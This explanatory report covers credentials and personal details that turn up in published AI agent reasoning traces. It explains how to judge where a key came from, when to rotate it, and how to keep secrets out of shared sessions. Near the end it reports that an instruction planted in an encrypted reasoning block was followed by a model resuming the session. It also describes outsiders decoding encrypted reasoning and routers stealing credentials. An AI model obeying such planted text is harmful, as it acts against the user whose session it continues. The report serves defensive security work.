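Repetition makes text much harder for a model to copy. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, built strings by repeating a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then changing some of the characters. The more repeats they left intact, the less accurately the models copied. A model seems to copy by searching the original for the last few characters it wrote and continuing from there, so it can continue from the wrong place if those characters occur more than once. A random key rarely contains repeats, but a settings file with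 several similar keys might cause the same error.

Software can also change a string. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands from real sessions. Claude Code's tool for running commands changed 12.0% of those containing code, escape sequences or long text before running them. When it changed backslashes, the wrong command usually ran without reporting an error.

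The reasoning may therefore contain the correct string while the visible record contains a damaged one. Passwords with unusual symbols are probably at more risk of this damage than keys made of letters and digits. In one recovered trace, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max decided to keep a database address in quotes because the password in it contained characters such as "|" and "~".

If nothing in the visible text nearly matches the key, the model didn't slightly miscopy it from there. It could still have miscopied it from something the user deleted.

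### Checking dates and public code

The owner of a key can often look up when the service issued it. If the service issued the key after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorised it. This is the simplest way to rule out training data, but it only works if the cutoff date is correct.

Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a later "training data cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were January and July 2025. Somebody using the earlier date would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't have memorised a key from April 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic listed June 2026 for all four of its current models, so with those models the test can rule out memorisation only for very recent keys.

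An issue date before the model's training cutoff is weak evidence that a key came from the training data, because keys from other sources can be just as old. Comparing the dates can also mislead if the developer switched models during the session and somebody checks the wrong model's cutoff. The comparison doesn't work well for passwords, because people reuse them.

The next step is to search for the key in public code from before the cutoff. Pasting a secret into a search engine reveals it to another company, so searching for only part of it is safer. Twelve random characters carry 72 bits, enough to make a chance match very unlikely.

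A copy of the key shows that the model could have seen it in training, provided the copy predates the training cutoff. A later copy may even be the published session itself. Finding no copy is weak evidence against memorisation, because the owner may have since deleted the file, or the key may have been in a web page or chat log instead.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Even an old public copy doesn't show that the key came from training, because people also paste keys that are already public. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. For each source, multiply its probability before the search by the probability of the search result if that source were correct, then divide by the total for all the sources:

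P(source | result) = P(source) × P(result | source) / total

All the numbers in this table are invented. The result is that the key turns up in old public code.

| Source | Probability before | Probability of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted text | 60% | 0.05 | 0.030 | 35% |
| Hidden context | 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 12% |
| Copying error | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
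| Training data | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 53% |
| Invention | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.085** | **100%** |

A miscopied or made-up key wouldn't match public code, which rules out both explanations. If the key came from training data, the probability of finding a match is 0.9 rather than 1 because the search might miss a copy. A match is 18 times as likely if the key came from training data as if the user deleted it, but deletion started out 12 times as likely, so training data ends up only slightly more likely than not.

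The answer depends heavily on how often keys in private sessions are already public. If one in a thousand were public instead of one in 20, the probability that the key came from training data would rise to about 98%. Nobody seems to have measured this rate. It is probably higher for developers of open-source projects, whose settings files may already be online.

It also matters how likely a model is to reproduce training text in the first place. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose training data is public. When the models were given ordinary sentences to continue, at most 0.03% of the outputs were exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with between 0.14% and 0.52% when they were given the start of a training document.

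These rates can't be used directly as starting probabilities, because they cover all outputs rather than just keys that somebody has already found. But if the starting probability were 1% for training data and 64% for deleted text, the same search result would raise the probability of training data to only about 18%.

Barmina and colleagues also found that models given no prompt, or just one common word, often reproduced as much training text as those given the start of a document. Most of the reproduced text was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the training data. So, before other evidence is considered, a key that appears in hundreds of public files is more likely to have come from training data than one that appears in a single file.

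### Running the session again without the key

The developer can test more directly whether the key came from the weights by removing the key from the session and rerunning the session many times. The developer has to remove it from the messages, tool results, system instructions, memory files and any earlier reasoning, or the model may copy it again.

If a random 35-character key still appears after these checks, the model must have stored it in its weights. Items that a model could guess need a comparison. Zhang and Mireshghallah, for example, used made-up email addresses to check whether their models were guessing. Passwords are especially misleading because models tend to repeat the ones they invent.

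If the key never reappears, the evidence is weaker. After a thousand runs without it, its chance of appearing in any one run is probably below 0.3%, because a chance that high would produce it at least once 95% of the time. But the scan covered far more than a thousand blocks of reasoning, enough to include much rarer events. In the invented example, suppose the chance of a thousand runs without the key is 40% if it came from training data and 100% if it didn't. The probability that it came from training data would then fall from 53% to about 31%.

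Outsiders can no longer read the full reasoning of Claude and GPT models, so only a provider could run the complete test.

Even if the key reappears, the model may have copied it from the context in the original session. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that copying and recall can produce identical text. They tried to detect a difference by comparing the model's internal activity with and without a passage in the context.

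Across nine open models, this comparison distinguished passages that had probably been in the training data from newer ones with a score of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored at most 0.60. However, the comparison shows whether a passage was likely in a model's training data, not whether the model used its memory of that passage for a particular output. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which Claude and GPT customers don't have.

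### Tools that trace text to its source

For a few models, researchers can search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool's index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The tool can then find a string much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the list, and about 42 halvings reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one.

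Barmina and colleagues built an open-source version, SimpleTrace, that handles large batches of text. In 360 test searches for text from the training data, it found the exact text every time. A team studying one of these open models could use it to check thousands of reasoning traces for keys.

Exact matching suits keys better than ordinary code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace became much less effective on passages longer than 15 tokens when variables were renamed, because each new name breaks the match. A key has to stay the same to work, so this problem affects the surrounding code more than the key.

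These tools need the full training data, so outsiders can't use them for Claude or GPT. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the training document caused the output. The user might have pasted the same key.

Other tools trace an output to passages in the context. The simplest approach is to remove one passage at a time and see how much less likely the output becomes, but this is slow when the context is long. *TracLLM* (2025) describes how to find the passages that contributed most to an output, including when investigating an attack afterward. *AttnTrace* (2025) addresses the same problem. An ordinary text search is easier for an API key, but context tracing is more useful for personal details that a model inferred from several documents. Neither method can find text that is no longer in the record.

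### Which of the 64 items a model could have guessed

The argument from randomness applies to the 11 API keys and most likely to the three access tokens, but not to most of the other items that appear only in the reasoning. If one of those turns out to be real, the model may have guessed it.

| Kind of item | Could a guess match a real value? |
|---|---|
| API keys and access tokens | Practically never, if the service generated them at random |
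| Passwords | Sometimes, because people choose familiar words and models have favourite passwords |
| Email addresses | Often, if the model knows the person's name and the usual format |
| Names | Often, because many people share common names |
| Dates of birth | Sometimes, since a century has only about 36,500 dates, or 15 bits |
| Postal addresses | Sometimes, because a plausible street and number may exist |
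| File paths and web addresses | Often, because many follow standard patterns |
| Account, session and internal identifiers | It depends on their length and whether they follow a sequence |

Of the 64 items, 40 are file paths, web addresses, names, email addresses, postal addresses or dates of birth. Finding that one of these is real would be little evidence of where it came from, though models didn't necessarily guess all 40.

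The best evidence on guessing concerns email addresses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the text that came before an address in their training data and checked whether they completed the address. The largest model succeeded for about 1% of addresses. On average, about 90% of a correctly completed address overlapped with the preceding text, compared with 50% of an address the models failed to complete. When less than half of the address overlapped, the models almost never succeeded.

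In another test, Luo and colleagues gave the models details such as a person's name and asked for their email address. About 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly close to the person's name. When the prompt contained strong enough clues, the models could also complete addresses that had never been in their training data.

Other research suggests that models do recall some personal details rather than guessing them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models repeated email and IP addresses from their training data much more often than phone numbers. A person's name can help a model guess an email address, but not an IP address. Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded email addresses that followed an obvious pattern from their experiments, and their models still recalled some of the others. To tell where a particular address came from, it helps to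 check how much of it the model could have worked out from the rest of the session.

An item's category isn't enough to tell whether a model could have guessed it. One recovered GPT-5.4 trace includes a file path with a ten-digit number as the name of the user's home folder, which could carry up to 33 bits. A database address in a Claude Opus 4.7 trace contains 20 random-looking letters, or about 94 bits if they are random. A model is very unlikely to guess a path or address like these, so a match with a real one would be nearly as informative as a match with a key.

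## When to treat a recovered secret as a live exposure

A recovered key is dangerous if it is real, it still works, and someone other than its owner could have obtained it. Finding a string in a reasoning trace doesn't establish any of these. Nobody reported how many of the credentials in the August 2026 scan worked.

The owner of a key can usually check whether it is real and active by logging in to the service that issued it, since many services list active keys with a few characters of each showing. This is better than trying the recovered string, because a string with one wrong character will fail even though the real key still works. A thief could still get in by trying every string that differs from it by one character, if the service didn't limit attempts.

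Working out who else could have obtained the key is harder. For a secret inside encrypted reasoning, a thief needed both the session file and a way to decode the reasoning. Green had shown by May 2026 that encrypted blocks could be reused outside their original conversation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that decoding 10,000 traces with a small model cost a negligible amount, and that many people responded to the work by reporting similar techniques. The scan's researchers were therefore probably not the only people who could read published reasoning, although the providers have since closed the route they used.

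A session first published after the fix is much safer than one that was public in June 2026. The publisher of an older session can't tell whether anyone decoded it, because the decoding would have happened through someone else's account with the AI provider.

### Leaked keys often keep working

The best recent figures on whether leaked keys still work concern Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reports that 88% of the leaked credentials researchers tested still authenticated. The researchers found 768 keys that gave full control of an account, including 526 root keys, which belong to the account itself rather than to one of its users. Constantin reports that a thief can still do a lot with a leaked key despite Amazon's policy for containing them.

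Leaks can also stay open for years. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,300 leaked AWS keys that had surfaced over a period beginning in August 2022.

Applying the 88% to the 16 reasoning-only credentials would be a mistake. Those include passwords and keys for other services, and a person who scrubbed a key from a session had noticed it and may also have cancelled it, though they may have thought scrubbing the file was enough.

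### How soon thieves try a stolen key

Dragos, a security company, ran the largest experiment on what happens to secrets sent to AI services. It put canaries in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the canaries included working AWS keys for empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each secret went into only one prompt, so if anybody used it, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and what route that prompt had taken.

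In the largest breach, an attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The stolen data included every request from those periods. The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to enable Amazon's AI models. The attacker also tried to add new users, which in a real account could have preserved access after the owner cancelled the stolen key.

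A thief can try a stolen key within seconds. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the researcher hrbrmstr (2026) left canary AWS keys in settings files on decoy machines. Over six days, an operator using six Google Cloud machines stole 53 of the keys and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator's script also looked for the settings files of coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor.

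Other people take longer. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that a link from one of the Dragos prompts turned up in a company chat 24 days later, where six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. A large US provider fetched another link more than two months after the only request that contained it. Opening a link is less serious than using a stolen key, but it shows somebody still had the prompt. Seeing no activity in the first week is therefore only modest reassurance.

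Accounts of the study disagree on how much of the testing was automated. McDaniel (2026) writes in *Dragos Canary Study* that no person seemed to be involved in testing the secrets. KBY Technologies describes somebody in France trying to log in to a server by manually typing passwords from two prompts. Both probably happened, since the study caught several unrelated groups.

These experiments show what thieves do with a key they can read, but not how many thieves decoded published reasoning. A program that searches files for keys can't find one inside encrypted text, so a key that appears only there is at less risk than one in the visible conversation.

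However, a residual key has usually been exposed in another way. Once an agent has opened a settings file, the key in it goes to the provider with every later request, perhaps dozens of times. If the developer uses a router, a service that forwards requests to whichever company will run the model, each company that handles the request can read it. Dragos found that a customer's instruction not to store data binds only the first of these companies.

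Some AI routers steal secrets sent through them. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports that 17 free routers touched AWS canary credentials that researchers had sent through them, and that one router used a private key to drain cryptocurrency. Some routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a developer who tried one briefly would have noticed nothing wrong.

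### How credentials in old agent sessions let an attacker into Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. In autumn 2026 an attacker broke into some of its systems using credentials from stored agent sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, sets out the steps:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, a key to a store of agent sessions. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from the store.
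2. The sessions were mostly from 2025. A small number contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
3. The attacker used those credentials to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used. From there the attacker reached archived source code, customer support data and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the system that delivers extensions to Cursor's users. They stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people could have received one.

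Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed in the sessions. The percentage of affected sessions is a poor measure of the harm, because a few working credentials were enough to start the break-in.

The sessions were mostly from 2025, so some of the credentials had probably kept working for ten months or more. The case shows that attackers read agent sessions for credentials. Cursor doesn't report whether the credentials were in the models' reasoning or in readable text, so the case isn't evidence that anybody has exploited hidden reasoning.

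A similar theft had happened at Together AI, which runs models for other companies. According to Cornelißen, a coding agent there accidentally published an access token while working on public code. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts, then searched them for credentials.

### The case for assuming compromise at once

Snyk, a security company that contributed to the August 2026 study, advises people who shared a session with its reasoning blocks to treat it as a potential disclosure of everything the model reasoned over. They should consider any sensitive information in the exposed reasoning breached, according to Snyk, including secrets they never saw and so could not have removed. Snyk sells security products, but its advice follows from the fact that people who shared a session can't read the blocks, can't tell who has copied them, and can't make others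 delete their copies.

Standard guidance on leaked credentials is similar. In its documentation on removing sensitive data from code, GitHub tells users to revoke or rotate a secret before they clean up the files. This order makes sense because revoking or rotating the secret renders every copy useless, including copies the owner doesn't know about, whereas deleting a file affects only that file.

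NIST, the US standards agency, sets a slightly higher bar for changing a password. Its digital identity guidelines require a service to make a user change a password when there is evidence that it has been compromised, but oppose changes on a fixed schedule. A password in a published encrypted block is a borderline case, because somebody could have obtained it but publication alone doesn't show that anybody did. Under Snyk's advice, that possibility is enough reason to change the password.

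The speed of theft is another reason to rotate a key before investigating its origin. If a thief can try a key within seconds, a developer who first spends a week working out whether it came from a deleted message or a memory file leaves the key working for that week. The tests of origin are most useful after rotation, for finding where else the key might be stored.

### What false alarms cost

Rotating a key takes work because the owner has to put the new key into every program that used the old one, and any program they miss will stop working when they cancel the old one. Jetstream Security's *llm keys are getting compromised are you protected* describes a company where malware reached the computer of an employee who kept API keys on the desktop, including some shared team keys. The company rotated every AI key that its developers and agents used, which significantly reduced productivity.

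Cursor accepted similar disruption when it switched off services "well beyond what the evidence required", which interrupted some features for customers. It also rotated credentials that it had no reason to think anyone had exposed. These steps were reasonable when Cursor knew an attacker was inside its systems, but they would be hard to justify for a single suspicious string in a hobby project.

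An owner can avoid most outages by creating the new key first, moving each program over, and then cancelling the old one. Until then, however, a thief can keep using the old key. If the account's logs show that somebody is misusing it, the owner should cancel it immediately and accept the outage.

A developer could waste an afternoon looking for an account that matches an invented key. No service issued the key, so there is nothing to rotate. After several such searches, the developer may start ignoring warnings, including the one about a real key.

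Checking that a key works before raising an alarm means using somebody else's credentials if the key belongs to a stranger. Researchers disagree about whether to do this. Truffle Security tests the keys it finds, while Zhao and colleagues left theirs untested. Even a harmless test can look like an attack to the owner, and if the key is a canary, planted to detect intruders, the test will set off the owner's alarm. Unauthorised access can also be a crime, whatever the intention.

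A person who finds a stranger's key usually doesn't need to test it. They can report it to the service that issued it, which can check the key and contact the owner without logging in as the owner.

### Comparing the cost of rotation with the expected loss

Suppose that p is the probability that somebody will misuse a key if the owner leaves it alone, L is the loss that would result, and c is the cost of rotating it. Leaving the key alone has an expected cost of p × L. Rotation costs c and, if it comes in time, prevents the loss. The owner should therefore rotate if

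p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If rotating the secret costs $200 and misuse would cost $50,000, rotation is worth it when the chance of misuse is above 200 / 50,000, or 0.4%. The owner should therefore rotate even if they are 99% sure that nothing will happen, because the remaining 1% chance is above that threshold.

| Example | Cost of rotation | Loss from misuse | Rotate if the probability is above |
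|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key for a paid service | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Key for a test account with a low spending limit | $200 | $500 | 40% |
| Key built into many programs | $20,000 | $50,000 | 40% |
| Key built into many programs that guard customer data | $20,000 | $5,000,000 | 0.4% |

The amounts are invented, but they show why no single rule suits every key. Spending limits and narrow permissions reduce L, and software that replaces keys automatically reduces c.

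The probability p has several parts, which can be multiplied:

p = P(real) × P(works, if real) × P(somebody obtains and misuses it, if it works)

A developer who finds an unfamiliar key in the reasoning of a published session might guess that it has a 60% chance of being real, a 50% chance of still working if it is real, and a 2% chance of being misused if it works. Multiplying these gives a 0.6% chance of misuse, which is just above the threshold for an ordinary key. The expected loss is $300, while rotating the key costs $200.

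Checking the account that issued the key would make the decision much clearer. If the key is listed as active, p rises to 2% and the expected loss to $1,000. If the developer checks every account the key could belong to and finds nothing close to it, the key isn't theirs to rotate. The check takes a few minutes and is more useful than debating whether the last factor is 1% or 3%.

The study by Dragos gives a rough probability that a key is stolen on its way to a model. The largest breach took about 200 keys from two million prompts, or one per 10,000 prompts (0.01%). This is far below 0.4%, so a key that passed through one prompt wouldn't normally need rotation for that reason alone. If an agent sent the key 100 times and each request carried the same independent risk, the probability of theft would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

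This calculation is crude because requests from one session usually go to the same provider within a short time, so the risks are not independent. Dragos also sent its prompts to many services, including cheap resellers, and the figure leaves out the two smaller breaches. A developer who learns that their own provider had a breach that day should ignore the average, because in the worst periods the attacker took every request.

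Rotation doesn't undo earlier misuse. If the key was public for months, the owner should also check the account's logs for unfamiliar activity and remove any users or keys that a thief may have added. If the logs are complete and show none, there was probably no loss, but somebody could still use the key until it's rotated.

### How the origin of a key changes the response

The person who ran the session can usually rotate a residual key or knows who can. They should then delete the reasoning blocks, which may contain other secrets.

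A key from hidden context needs the same response, and its source also needs correcting. If the key came from a memory file, the developer has to remove it from that file or replace it with only a reference to the new key. If it came from an application's system instructions, it belongs to the application's maker, who may not know that the instructions leaked.

The owner of a memorised key may be a stranger who has never used an AI agent. Deleting the published file is still worthwhile, but the key was exposed before the session began and stays in the model's weights. Cancelling the key is the only complete remedy, and only the owner or the issuing service can do it.

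If the key has been in public code for years, the session adds little danger, since thieves can search the code directly. But the session may be how somebody first notices the leak. The rule for rotation still applies, but the finder bears the cost of reporting the key, while the owner bears the loss from misuse. If reporting takes $20 worth of the finder's time and misuse would cost the owner $50,000, reporting is worthwhile overall when the probability of misuse is above 0.04%. Some finders won't report the key because they gain nothing from it.

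After the break-in, Cursor sent administrators a list of the specific keys to rotate and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. Someone who finds a key but can't identify its owner can still ask the issuing service to revoke it.

A developer doesn't need to rotate an invented key unless the agent installed it somewhere, so they should search the project for it before dismissing it. An invented password that is in use is worth replacing even if nobody has seen it, because it may be easy to guess.

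If the origin remains unclear, the developer should act as if the secret came from the source that would do the most harm if ignored. They should check their own accounts first, because a live key there is the most likely serious problem and the easiest to fix.

### Personal details

Since most personal details can't be replaced, the useful responses are to limit further copying and warn the people affected so they can watch for fraud. To limit copying, the publisher can take the file down, remove older versions from the site's history, and ask anyone known to have copied it to delete their copy.

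The warning should be specific. Cursor contacted affected customers individually, which is more useful than a public notice that some data may have leaked. If a session contains one client's address, a short message to that client would serve the same purpose.

Organisations may also have legal duties. As originally written, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to report a breach to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the reporting rules. The risk from an encrypted block is hard to judge, because encryption usually lowers it, but outsiders could get around the encryption here for a time.

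European authorities disagree about whether a model that reproduces a detail from its weights itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs, not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was stricter in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, and that regulators should judge this case by case.

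Under the Board's test, if a model writes a private person's real address that wasn't in its context, that would be evidence against anonymity, but only once it's clear where the address came from. If it was in a memory file, the problem lies with whoever kept the file. If the model guessed it from a name and a town, it may be weak evidence of what the model stored in training.

People who find their details in a model's output can ask the provider to delete or block those details. The provider can filter them from the model's answers fairly easily, but removing them from the weights is much harder, as researchers found in the unlearning experiments.

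An invented personal detail may need a response too. If the model linked a made-up address to a crime or an illness, and a real family lives there, the publisher should remove the passage even though no secret leaked.

### Actions by origin

| Likely origin | What to do about a credential | What to do about a personal detail | What else to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted from the conversation | Rotate it and check the account's logs | Take the file down and warn the person | Remove the reasoning blocks from every copy you control |
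| Hidden context, such as a memory file | Rotate it, or tell the application's maker | As above | Remove the value from the memory file or instructions |
| Training data | Report it to the owner or the issuing service, without testing it | Ask the model's provider to delete or block it | Take down the public copy if you can find its host |
| Invention | Nothing, unless the agent installed it somewhere | Remove it if it could be mistaken for a fact about a real person | Search the project for the value |
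| Copying error | Find the original and rotate that | Treat the original as the exposed detail | Check for other near matches |
| Unknown | Check your own accounts, then rotate any key that could match | Assume that it is real and limit access | Keep a private note of where it appeared, without the value |

If several keys need rotating, Cursor's approach of starting with the riskiest is sensible. Keys in readable text should usually come before similar keys that appear only in encrypted reasoning, because a thief needs no special method to read the exposed text.

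### Keeping secrets out of shared reasoning

The simplest protection is to remove every reasoning block before sharing a session. Snyk calls this the only remedy open to users. Readers lose little because they can't read the blocks, although nobody can then resume the session with its original reasoning. People who share sessions to show how a model reasons can include a visible summary instead, after checking it for secrets.

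Removing the blocks also protects anyone who resumes the session. The researchers who ran the scan showed that someone could plant an instruction in an encrypted block, and that a model continuing the session would follow it as if it were the model's own earlier reasoning.

The developer should remove the blocks from a copy before the first upload, because on sites that keep a version history, deleting them later leaves them in the earlier version. The developer should then run a cleaning tool on the readable text and check any other files that go with the session. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on security, describes an export tool that left out the obvious sensitive files but included error reports with access tokens in plain text. An AI agent's account is weak evidence on its own, but the mistake is easy to make.

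Never giving the model the secret is safer still. A developer can keep keys in a separate store and let the agent refer to them by name, so that the program inserts the real key only when it contacts the service. The model can then write "use the payment key" in its reasoning without revealing the key. The developer also has to stop the agent from opening the file that contains the key or running commands that print it.

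Some tools block secrets before they reach a model. McDaniel recommends one sold by GitGuardian, which checks text on the developer's own computer. Such tools can miss passwords, as tools that clean files afterwards do, but a secret they catch never enters the context, so routers can't read it and reasoning blocks can't preserve it.

When an agent needs a working credential, the aim is to limit what a thief could do with it. A key that expires after an hour is useless by the time anyone publishes the session. A key that can read only one folder, or that works only from the company's own network, is also much less useful to a thief. Cursor has added such network restrictions where its suppliers allow them.

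It also helps to reduce the number of companies that can read a prompt, although the company that runs the model still can. Based on the Dragos findings, Cornelißen lists three options: choosing the company that runs the model instead of accepting a router's default, avoiding resale marketplaces, and buying directly from the model's maker.

Developers can also use canaries themselves. A team could put a unique fake AWS key in the settings file of a test project, let its agents work there as usual, and wait for an alarm. If somebody tries the key, the team knows that a session leaked and can rotate the real keys from the same period. If nobody does, the sessions may still have leaked to somebody who hasn't tried the key.
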